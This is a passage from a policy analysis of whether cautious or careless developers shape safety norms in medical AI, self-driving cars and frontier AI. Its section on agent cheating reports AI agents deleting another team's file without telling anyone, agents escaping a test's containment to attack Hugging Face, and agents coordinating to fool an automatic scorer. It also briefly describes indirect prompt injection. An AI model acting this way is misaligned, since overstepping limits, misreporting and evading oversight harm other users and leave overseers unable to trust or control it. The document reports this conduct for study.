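Hospitals' wealth, rather than their expertise, may explain their testing. A rich hospital can afford both programmers to build models and statisticians to test them, so its testing might not depend on anything the programmers learned. Separating the two explanations would require following the same hospitals before and after they hired such staff, but Nong's survey and a later one each covered hospitals at only one point in time.

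Obermeyer and colleagues' audit of a commercial algorithm shows why testing for bias matters. Health systems used the algorithm to pick out patients who needed extra care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that the algorithm treated past spending on a patient as a measure of illness. Less money goes to Black patients than to equally sick white patients, so the algorithm passed over Black patients who needed help. Obermeyer's team found the bias by comparing records of 49,618 patients at one academic hospital. A doctor who saw one recommendation at a time could hardly have noticed it.

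### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, the leading supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, built a model to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone outside the company had published a test. Wong, Otles and colleagues then ran it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays, and *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises what they found:

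- It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.
- Of every 100 patients it flagged, 88 did not have sepsis.
- Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the right one 63% of the time. Tossing a coin would achieve 50%.

The model caught about 840 of 2,552 cases of sepsis and wrongly flagged roughly 6,100 other people. Some of its correct alerts were of little help because doctors were already treating the patients. *Bending the patient safety curve*, a review of AI and patient safety, reports that the model picked up a patient who had not received timely antibiotics in only 7% of the 2,552 cases.

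Epic's own evaluation had been much more favourable. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, which proposes principles for evaluating AI in healthcare, cites the gap as an example of what happens when developers test a model on patients who differ from those it will serve. The outside test also covered only one health system, so the model may have done better or worse elsewhere. Each hospital could find out only by evaluating the model on its own records.

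This example comes close to the claimed pattern, in which specialists stay out of the market and others set the standard. Researchers had published more than 1,800 studies of AI for predicting sepsis, yet hospitals had not widely adopted any of the resulting models. Epic filled the gap because its model came with the records system hospitals already used, and few hospitals seem to have asked for evidence before accepting it. But nothing suggests that the researchers had held back out of caution, and Epic itself knew hospital software better than almost anyone.

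### Whether careful hospitals wait

Researchers could compare hospitals' decisions about generative AI with how each hospital had handled predictive models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey that 2,174 hospitals answered. It counted a hospital as a user if it had connected a large language model to its patient records, for example to draft messages or notes. It found that 31.5% already used generative AI and another 24.7% planned to start within a year.

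Hospitals with experience of older AI tended to adopt generative AI sooner. Among hospitals that used machine-learning predictions within their records system, 52.8% already had generative AI, compared with 4.5% of hospitals with no predictive models.

The survey also covered whether hospitals used their own data for three checks on predictive models: testing for accuracy, testing for bias, and monitoring after introduction. A check counts in the table if the hospital applied it to most or all of its models.

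| Checks on predictive models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 19.4% | 52.3% |
| One | 61.1% | 17.6% | 21.3% |
| Two | 55.0% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| All three | 40.2% | 40.2% | 19.6% |

Hospitals that did all three checks were the least likely to avoid generative AI, but many were about a year behind others in adopting it. Among hospitals that used it or planned to soon, those that did all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those that did one, after adjustment for size, ownership and other characteristics. Everson and colleagues suggest that these hospitals could have started but wanted stronger evidence first.

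This is the best support in the hospital data for a link between expertise and restraint. The restraint is mild, since delaying a message-drafting tool by a year is far from refusing to use it. Hospitals in the habit of checking tended to wait, while those that had merely used AI before tended to move faster. Companies that treat years of operation as proof of caution may be confusing experience with the habit of checking.

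However, the 2,174 answers may represent far fewer decisions, because more than two-thirds of the hospitals belonged to a larger group, and a group can decide for all its hospitals at once. For-profit hospitals were unusual in that 6.5% used generative AI and 51.4% planned to within a year. A few large chains with the same timetable could produce the 51.4% figure without any hospital weighing the evidence for itself.

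A hospital's records-system supplier mattered at least as much as its own habits. Among Epic's customers, 48.8% already used generative AI, compared with 15.6% of Oracle's. Many hospitals seem to have adopted it when their supplier offered it. If so, the supplier's decision to release it was decisive, and a hospital with no statisticians was relying on the supplier's caution.

All these figures come from staff describing their own hospitals, and only about half of those invited replied. The figures also exclude patients who consult a chatbot such as ChatGPT Health at home, where no hospital can check it.

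### Grades for nine AI companies

No comparable survey exists for frontier developers, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine of them. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It produced the Summer 2026 grades in three steps:

1. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They used public documents, news reports, tests of the companies' models, and a survey of the companies.
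2. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in the areas they knew. They marked against a fixed standard instead of ranking the companies, and each decided how much weight to give an indicator.
3. The institute turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each area, and then averaged the six areas.

The table sets the results against the year in which each company or its AI laboratory began.

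| Company | Began | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 (first Qwen language model 2023) | 0.87 | D− | No |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 2013 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | F | No |
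| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | F | No |

Older companies did better on the whole, and all three failing grades went to companies founded in 2023. The rank correlation between age and score is about 0.7 if Alibaba's age is counted from its first Qwen model, and 0.5 if it is counted from the start of its cloud business. With nine companies, a correlation at least as strong as the lower one, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in six.

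Anthropic is the main exception because it has the highest score despite being 11 years younger than Google DeepMind, though its founders had worked at OpenAI. The table also doesn't support the idea that experts deploy least, since the three highest scorers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have models that are among the most widely used in the world.

Following the same companies over time avoids some of the problems of comparing different ones. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, every company gained about half a year of experience. Of the eight with a grade in both, only Meta improved. Three stayed the same and four fell, though OpenAI lost its C+ by only 0.02 points. The panel criticised companies for weakening pledges to pause, among other things. The institute had also added two indicators and a new expert, so part of the decline may come from changes in the marking.

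### What a company can gain by disclosing

A company can raise its grade by publishing more, because the experts can assess only what they can see. One of the six areas is information sharing, and answering the Future of Life Institute's survey is one of the indicators. The five companies that answered have the five highest scores. A careful company that publishes little would score badly, though openness may be a sign of care. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little about them, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

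The grades for current harms depend more on how models perform and less on what companies promise. Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI and Google a C, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba a C−, and Meta a D−. The gap between the leaders and the two Chinese companies is much smaller here than in governance or risk assessment, so some of the difference in overall scores may reflect how much each company writes down. However, the grades for current harms also cover matters other than model behaviour, such as military use.

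Many of the indicators have little to do with restraint in releasing models. They include watermarks, whistleblowing rules and whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could score well on these and still release early. The evidence also ends before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### How often AI agents cheat

Results from direct tests of models are harder for a company to improve through paperwork. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte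 file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
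| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which also lead the safety index, have the lowest cheating rates, and xAI, which failed the index, has one of the highest. Google doesn't fit this pattern, because it has the longest record in AI research of the four, yet one of its models cheated in 8.0% of runs and another in 62.8%. That is a wider gap than the one between OpenAI's best model and xAI's. A company's experience hardly changes between two of its models, so something else must explain most of the difference, such as the model's size or how Google trained it.

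Small differences in the table mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's rate. But a margin of that size could not explain the gap between Google's two models, or between Claude Opus 5 and its successor.

Google may not have known how often Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on this test, since Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so a high rate doesn't prove that the release was reckless. Judging Google's restraint would require knowing what its own tests found before the launch and whether it considered waiting. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, so some companies may know more about their models' weaknesses than others.

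The ranking also depends on which danger is considered. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. A customer worried about hackers and one worried about dishonest agents could reasonably disagree about which developer was more careful.

An average rate also doesn't show how serious each incident is. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from the closed system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. GPT-6.2 Astra, released four months later, had the lowest cheating rate in the table, but even at 0.8%, it would cheat on about 8,000 of every million tasks like those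 in the test.

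## Who wrote the rules

A company can influence an industry's rules by supplying their wording, such as a duty to publish a safety policy, or through behaviour that determines how much the rules require. A careful developer might supply the wording while the behaviour of less careful rivals determines how much it requires. Researchers can trace the two kinds of influence separately through bills, amendments and successive versions of company policies.

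### California's permits and Texas's authorisations

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and offering a driverless service. For years, Texas required no permit. It now requires authorisation for any commercial driverless service, and has been able to enforce this since 28 May 2026, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

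| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Three permits, one for each stage | One authorisation, with no fee and no expiry date |
| Evidence | Includes results of earlier testing | A written statement that the car meets six requirements |
| Regulator's choice | Can refuse | Must approve a complete application |
| Dangerous cars | Can suspend a permit at once | Must first give notice and time to fix the fault |

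The six requirements in Texas include obeying traffic law, carrying insurance and being able to stop safely if the automation fails. A company must also give the police a plan for how emergency crews should deal with its cars. It doesn't have to submit test results or crash rates.

Texas is also slow to stop a dangerous service. The department can act on safety grounds only if a car's operation has caused serious injury or is likely to, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The company first gets time to fix the fault and can then ask for a review, so a suspension may not take effect until 20 days after the department's decision. Yet the department can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork. California's November order barring Waymo from freeways followed incidents that injured nobody, and would have been harder to issue in Texas.

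The Texas rules suit a newcomer with little evidence, but a newcomer didn't necessarily write them. Engadget reported in *Texas will require permits for self-driving cars starting in September* that the governor signed the law at about the time Tesla launched its Austin taxis. The law made Texas stricter than before. The sponsor's statement of intent doesn't mention driverless cars and instead discusses another part of the law, which lets trucking companies require safety equipment without this counting as evidence that their contractors are employees.

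Tesla's influence is clearer in driver assistance, which the Texas authorisation doesn't cover. Brooks (2026), who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told a House subcommittee that several carmakers were preparing to follow Tesla in making vague promises about what their systems can do. He called the lack of regulation the "Level 2 Loophole". In March 2026, after investigating two fatal crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended federal safety rules for these systems. NHTSA had not responded by mid-year, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

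In this case, a market practice has lasted for years without a rule to replace it. But not all of Tesla's rivals copied its weak check on drivers' attention. In 2017, General Motors began selling a system that monitors the driver with a camera.

### The safety case in the SELF DRIVE Act

Congress has never passed a law devoted to the safety of driverless cars. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would be the first. Under the text that Bilirakis (2026), in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390*, put forward in February, a company could not sell an automated driving system without first developing a safety case. This is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It would have to cover:

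- the hardware, software and sensors, and what happens when one of them fails
- the roads and conditions in which the system is meant to drive
- the company's hazard analyses, its assessment of the system's performance, and the criteria it used to judge that performance
- how the system handles specific tasks, such as responding to pedestrians, school buses and emergency vehicles

Careful companies already work this way, and Waymo published its own approach to safety cases in 2023. But the bill sets no minimum level of safety, because each company would choose its own criteria for acceptable performance. By contrast, a separate bill on driverless trucks would require a safety case showing that a truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*).

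The SELF DRIVE Act also makes some useful parts of a safety case optional. A company could leave out how it monitors cars in use, checks software updates and learns from incidents. Those parts are the most relevant to Waymo's trouble with school buses, which continued after a software update.

*Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, identifies a problem with enforcing the bill. Federal vehicle standards must use objective terms, but the bill relies on words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient". If NHTSA found a safety case inadequate, the company could reasonably dispute what those words meant.

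Brooks mainly objects that companies would not routinely have to file their safety cases. He compared a safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". The last part is slightly exaggerated. NHTSA could demand to see a safety case, as it demanded answers from Tesla about the Cybercab, but it would have to know when to ask.

Filing matters more because the bill's pre-emption clause would let federal law override state law. Once a company had developed a safety case, no state could prohibit it from selling its system or putting it into commerce. A safety case that no regulator had read could therefore override a state's permit rules.

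Critics did influence the wording. In January Brooks warned that the draft would weaken state powers over traffic, insurance, vehicle registration, inspections and congestion. The February text explicitly protects all of these. It also lets states keep regulating how vehicles operate, but only in ways unrelated to the design or performance of the automation. Based on the January draft, Sidley thought states might still be able to revoke an existing operating licence. It is unclear whether California could still have issued its freeway order, which was about how Waymo's software performed.

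The bill would require companies to report their driverless mileage every quarter for at least five years, so outsiders could calculate crash rates for Tesla and other companies that don't publish their mileage. But Brooks said the draft required less detailed crash reports than NHTSA already collects, and the February text would stop states from demanding their own crash reports.

The bill has made little progress since winter. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 on 10 February, after Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had helped write it, withdrew her support (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Pre-emption was also a major obstacle to an earlier attempt. The House passed a SELF DRIVE Act unanimously in 2017, but the Senate version never reached a vote (Eno Center for Transportation, *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

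Peters and colleagues report that by June the full committee had still not reached agreement and had left major driverless provisions out of a related vehicle safety bill. But another committee passed the truck rules by 62 votes to 2 as part of a highway bill. After Democrats won the House in November, Rick Larsen, who is likely to lead that committee, said he would not start the highway bill from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). The SELF DRIVE Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

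### What Waymo and Tesla asked for

Waymo and Tesla, often described as the most and least cautious companies in the industry, both asked Congress for national rules. An industry group that represents Waymo pushed for the SELF DRIVE Act (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026), and Tesla also supported it (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). The head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association asked senators to adopt ideas from a framework that the association had written (Farrah, *Hit the Road, Mac*, 2026).

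Waymo and Tesla both support the bill, which suggests that it favours neither company's safety practices. Both would gain from one set of rules for every state. Waymo could base its safety case on more than 200 million driverless miles, while Tesla could rely on evidence that it chose and judged itself.

Self-driving developers disagree about technology. Tesla and some newer companies use "end-to-end" systems, in which a single neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, argued that better AI offers no shortcut to safe driving. He told Axios that Waymo had tried an end-to-end system and found that, used alone, it could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale Waymo operates. He said a car's mistake has immediate consequences, whereas a chatbot's user can ask again after a wrong answer.

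Thirumalai also said that Waymo's systems detected their surroundings much better with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) than with any of them missing. Tesla relies on cameras alone. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo. Waymo's experience makes the argument more credible, but its own end-to-end system may have been worse than Tesla's.

Regulators could use Waymo's experience without adopting its design. A rule requiring lidar would exclude Tesla however safely its cars drove, but a rule about how cars behave near school buses would let Tesla try to pass with cameras. NHTSA is planning rules about behavior. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and tests to measure them. The plan followed Waymo's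 incidents with construction zones and school buses, so Waymo, the most experienced company, is shaping the tests partly through its failures.

Meanwhile NHTSA has changed other rules to fit new products. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars that no human will ever drive, which would help Tesla's Cybercab. The cars would still have to stop within the same distance, so changing the rule to suit a new design wouldn't necessarily make it less strict.

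### Medical devices and their predecessors

In medicine, the law lets earlier products help set the standard for later ones. The FDA bases 510(k) clearance on a comparison between the new device and one already on sale, called the predicate. If the predicate reached the market with little evidence, later companies may not need much either.

A new kind of device has no predicate, so it can go through the De Novo route, in which the FDA reviews it and sets conditions for later devices of the same type. Two De Novo decisions in 2018 rested on very different evidence. The FDA authorised software from Viz.ai that alerts specialists to a possible stroke, after a study of 300 existing brain scans. Two months later it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images, after a trial with 900 patients. Competitors could then use either device as a predicate.

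IDx-DR is a good counterexample to the claim that careful developers leave others to set norms. Its maker ran a substantial trial and still reached the market first. Competitors then had to show that their systems performed as well. The FDA may have asked less of Viz.ai because a doctor still reads every scan, so the two standards may reflect different risks as well as different developers.

Some medical software avoids FDA review. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device if it meets conditions such as not analysing medical images and letting the professional check the reasons for its advice. In 2022 the FDA interpreted this exemption narrowly and treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of several options, as a device. In January 2026 it relaxed this position, saying it did not intend to enforce device rules where only one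 recommendation was clinically appropriate and the software met the other conditions.

The new guidance leaves more of the checking to hospitals, although about four in ten of those using predictive models had not tested them for accuracy. It also moves the rules closer to existing practice, since hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model without FDA clearance. But the FDA may not have been following Epic, because the Trump administration was loosening rules in many industries. The exemption also doesn't cover advice given directly to patients, as in ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched a day after the FDA published the guidance.

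Experienced organisations have also tried to write standards themselves. Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford, Google and Microsoft were among the early members of the Coalition for Health AI, which proposed a national network of laboratories to test medical AI. Critics said this would favour incumbents, because start-ups would need approval from laboratories run by large health systems that were developing their own AI. Republican members of Congress expressed concern to the FDA about this conflict of interest in 2024, and officials in the Trump administration's health department later made similar criticisms.

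The charge has some merit, since a testing fee or a long wait would hurt a start-up more than Google. But small hospitals without statisticians need somebody to test the products they buy, and few organisations outside the large health systems have enough patient data to do it. In 2025 the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance that recommended local testing and monitoring. The coalition's members had the expertise to write a standard, but the government would not give them the power to enforce it.

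### How company policies became law

The safety frameworks of frontier developers came partly from outside the companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to adopt it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write a framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025, only twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

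METR also compared what the policies contained.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 |
| Dangerous capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to reveal a model's full abilities | 7 |

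Anthropic's policy had all seven elements, but other companies were least likely to adopt the ones that could burden them most. Every company promised some form of oversight, but a third did not say when they would stop developing a model. These counts record only whether a policy mentions an element, not how strict it is, so they probably make the policies look more alike than they are.

California turned the practice into a legal duty with Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set those thresholds, so a company can comply by publishing and following a weak framework.

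Anthropic supported SB 53, and its policy was an early model for the kind of document the law requires. But companies that opposed regulation also affected how much the law demands. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they emphasised transparency, which became the basis of SB 53.

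The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in one respect, requiring developers who sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Independent experts drafted the code in 2025 after consulting nearly 1,000 participants.

Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is a poor guide to caution, because xAI and Mistral failed the 2026 safety index and Meta did not. Meta's refusal didn't exempt it from the Act or weaken the code for anyone else.

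Congress has added nothing comparable. Eleven AI bills passed committees in summer 2026, including one that would require outside audits of advanced AI developers, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### How companies weakened their promises

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it removed that unilateral commitment, mainly arguing that less careful developers would set the pace if it paused. It also argued that a company could not provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy relies more on regular public risk reports and on recommendations for the whole industry.

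Google and OpenAI had already made parts of their policies depend on what competitors did. In February 2025 Google wrote that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

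Meta's policy takes rivals into account less obviously, by defining its thresholds in terms of how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a competitor had already released a model that gave the same help, Meta's model might fall below the threshold without being any less capable. GovAI identified this problem with measuring a model's risk against that of competitors' models.

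Other definitions prevent this drift. To judge whether a model gives novices dangerous help with biological weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Google measures a model's effect relative to a world without generative AI. A rival's release in 2026 changes neither baseline. But OpenAI can still relax the safeguards it applies to models that cross the threshold.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found that four developers had weakened their pledges to pause. California's SB 53 makes it harder to do this quietly, because a developer that makes an important change to its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the developer doesn't need the state's approval to make the change.

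### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop the pause commitment. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signatories included both safety researchers and people who wanted AI to develop faster.

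The organisers singled out Anthropic, although it had the highest score in the 2026 safety index. They were comparing it with its own warnings and earlier promises, while the index compared all the companies with a fixed standard. When the company that has done the most to write an industry's safety policies retreats from them, it also does more damage to them than another company would, because competitors can cite its example.

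Anthropic's defence depends on what would happen if it stopped. If its rivals continued at the same speed, Anthropic would lose customers and influence by pausing, and nobody would be much safer. If some of them slowed down too, the argument would be weaker. Twelve days after the statement appeared, Anthropic put off training its latest model. The delay shows that Anthropic still considers some unilateral delay worthwhile, though the timing doesn't show that the statement caused it.

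### Whether rivals set the strictness

The order of the changes gives some support to the idea that careful developers write safety policies and their rivals determine how strict those policies are. Anthropic published the first policy, Google and OpenAI added their competitor clauses in 2025, and Anthropic gave up its pause commitment a year later. But Anthropic was responding partly to what it expected rivals to do, since it said the least careful developers were not yet setting the pace.

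The rising cost of a pause could explain the same sequence. In 2023 no model was close to the most dangerous thresholds, so a promise to stop there cost almost nothing. By 2026 models were far more capable and earned far more money, and a pause would have been expensive for Anthropic even without competitors. Researchers would need to see what a developer did when it approached a threshold with a large lead over its competitors to separate the two explanations. If it kept its promise, competition would be the more likely reason for the retreat.

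A company with a weak policy can also do more than the policy requires. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, although its policy contained a competitor clause and its rivals were still releasing models.

Rivals have less influence over safety norms where a regulator can enforce a higher standard. California's transport officials could order Waymo off the freeways regardless of how its competitors behaved, and the FDA can require a trial for a new kind of device. SB 53 lets California fine a frontier developer for breaking its own safety policy, but not for writing a weak one.

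## Ways to keep the least cautious developer from setting the standard

A regulator with the power to refuse or withdraw permission can stop a careless developer from deciding how strict an industry's rules are. Developers could also decide together, publish their failures, pay for the harm they cause, or promise to slow down if their rivals do. Some argue that a careful developer should instead stay ahead of the careless ones and lead by example.

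### Deciding as a group

The unilateralist's curse arises because one optimist is enough to cause a release. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which asks people to become less willing to act alone for the common good, by just enough to cancel the resulting bias toward release. People can follow it by sharing their evidence, correcting their own estimates, or letting the group decide. If the group decides, a developer can still think the others are wrong, as long as it doesn't act on that belief.

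The earlier example of four experts and a much less accurate novice shows how much the choice of rule matters.

| Rule | Chance that a release worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a release worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer can deploy alone | 36.9% | Almost 100% |
| The average of the five estimates must be above zero | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| At least three of the five must agree | 0.1% | 99.9% |
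| All five must agree | About 1 in 12 million | 63.1% |

A majority vote cuts the chance of the harmful release from more than one in three to about one in 1,000, because at least two experts have to make the same mistake as the novice. Averaging works less well because one wild estimate from the novice can outweigh four sensible ones. Weighting each estimate by its accuracy would cut the chance to about one in 36,000, but the group would first have to agree on who the experts are, and the novice may not accept that it is a novice.

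Requiring all five to agree gives each member a veto. This almost eliminates the harmful release but blocks the good one 36.9% of the time, usually because the novice objects. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their example is a Norse myth in which the god Baldr can leave the underworld only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. If good and harmful releases were equally common, and mistakes were as frequent as in the table, the harm would have to be about 380 times the benefit before a veto did better than a majority vote.

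Scientific publishing offers an example. In the early 2000s, a group of journals agreed to screen risky papers and take outside advice on them, after the publication of two studies that some thought could help people make biological weapons. Bostrom and colleagues say this may have helped, but they have no measure of how much. Journals also give up less by rejecting a paper than a developer does by shelving a product.

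A vote corrects random mistakes but not a motive that all the voters share. If each of the five developers would also earn profits worth 1.5 from the harmful release and counted them in its estimate, a majority would approve the release 94% of the time. The vote would also leave out the people who bear the harm and anyone who thought the technology too dangerous to develop. Bostrom and colleagues discuss widening the vote to include such people but don't settle who should take part.

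### Permission before release

Under a licensing system, a regulator who earns nothing from a release decides whether it can go ahead. The developer submits test results or a safety case and cannot deploy until the regulator accepts them, so a careless company that applies first won't necessarily be the first to sell. California's permits for driverless cars work this way, as does the FDA's review of new kinds of medical device. California's permits apply only within the state, however, and Tesla started its driverless taxi service in Texas, where the rules are looser.

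The obvious drawback of requiring permits is delay. Waymo's cars have had about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had, so a slow permit office could have caused injuries by keeping them off the road. One way to limit the delay is to give permission in stages, as California does. Choi and colleagues cite a similar proposal by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, with separate policies for experiments and public release. A developer could then gather evidence from a small deployment while the regulator decided whether to allow a larger one.

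*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two identical firms, each developing an AI system. The systems improve with time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and better systems do less harm. The first firm to release takes 70% of the market, so each is tempted to launch just before the other.

The table shows Qi's results for one set of numbers. The quality figures and the row in which firms keep improving their systems are calculated from Qi's formulas. Time is in arbitrary units, and the last column shows the benefits to society minus the harm.

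| Rule | Time of release | Quality, as a share of the maximum | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.38 | 32% | −0.59 |
| Required wait, system frozen | 0.38 | 17% | −1.14 |
| Required wait, firms keep improving the system | 0.58 | 44% | −0.18 |
| Tax on expected harm | 0.78 | 54% | 0.11 |
| Credible pledges to wait | 2.40 | 91% | 0.70 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 93% | 0.71 |

A required wait bars a firm from selling its system for a fixed period after announcing that it is finished. If two competing firms must also stop improving their systems during the wait, both announce earlier to keep their place in the queue. They sell on the same date as they would have without the rule, but with a worse product.

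According to Qi, this result depends on three conditions. The regulator must bar developers from changing the system during the wait, competition must be intense, and an early announcement must secure an early place in the market. Drug reviews meet the first condition, because a company cannot change a drug's formula while the FDA examines it. If developers can keep fixing problems during the wait, the same delay improves the product.

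A minimum standard avoids the problem because an unfinished system fails no matter how early the firm submits it. But somebody has to define the standard, and Qi notes that the European bodies writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act have repeatedly fallen behind. Qi also notes that a vague standard may do little more than delay releases. A standard that is too strict keeps good products from people for too long.

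Established companies may also shape the rules in their own favor, since a regulator without experts has to get advice from the companies it regulates. Critics made this objection to the Coalition for Health AI's plan for testing laboratories. Governments can reduce this risk by employing their own testers, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute, and by setting rules for how a product must perform rather than how a company must build it.

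Requiring developers to get permission before release cannot prevent every problem. Some dangers appear only later, when people find new uses for a model or connect it to other software, as O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment corrections*. They suggest developers prepare to restrict particular users, the number of requests, or certain abilities and uses, and to shut the model down if necessary. They also warn that a company may fall behind less careful rivals if it is the only one to withdraw a model. A regulator can avoid this by imposing the same restriction on every company whose product has the same fault. None of these measures works for a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

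### Letting buyers see the record

Disclosure could help a careful developer without giving anyone the power to forbid a release. If buyers know how safe each product is, they can refuse to buy dangerous ones or pay less for them. Askell and colleagues describe this pressure from buyers as one of the ordinary reasons companies make safe products, but they think it is weaker for AI. Few buyers can judge a complex model for themselves, just as few passengers can judge an aircraft's software.

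Because Waymo publishes its mileage, outsiders can calculate its crash rate, which they can't do for Tesla's taxis. A rule requiring every company to report both crashes and miles would let a careful newcomer show that it is safe and keep a careless one from concealing a poor record by withholding data.

There is less evidence that buyers would act on the information. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model without an outside test, and the consumers who know least about AI tend to be the most eager to use it. Anthropic's app gained popularity during the company's dispute with the US military, but many new customers may have been responding to the publicity or the politics.

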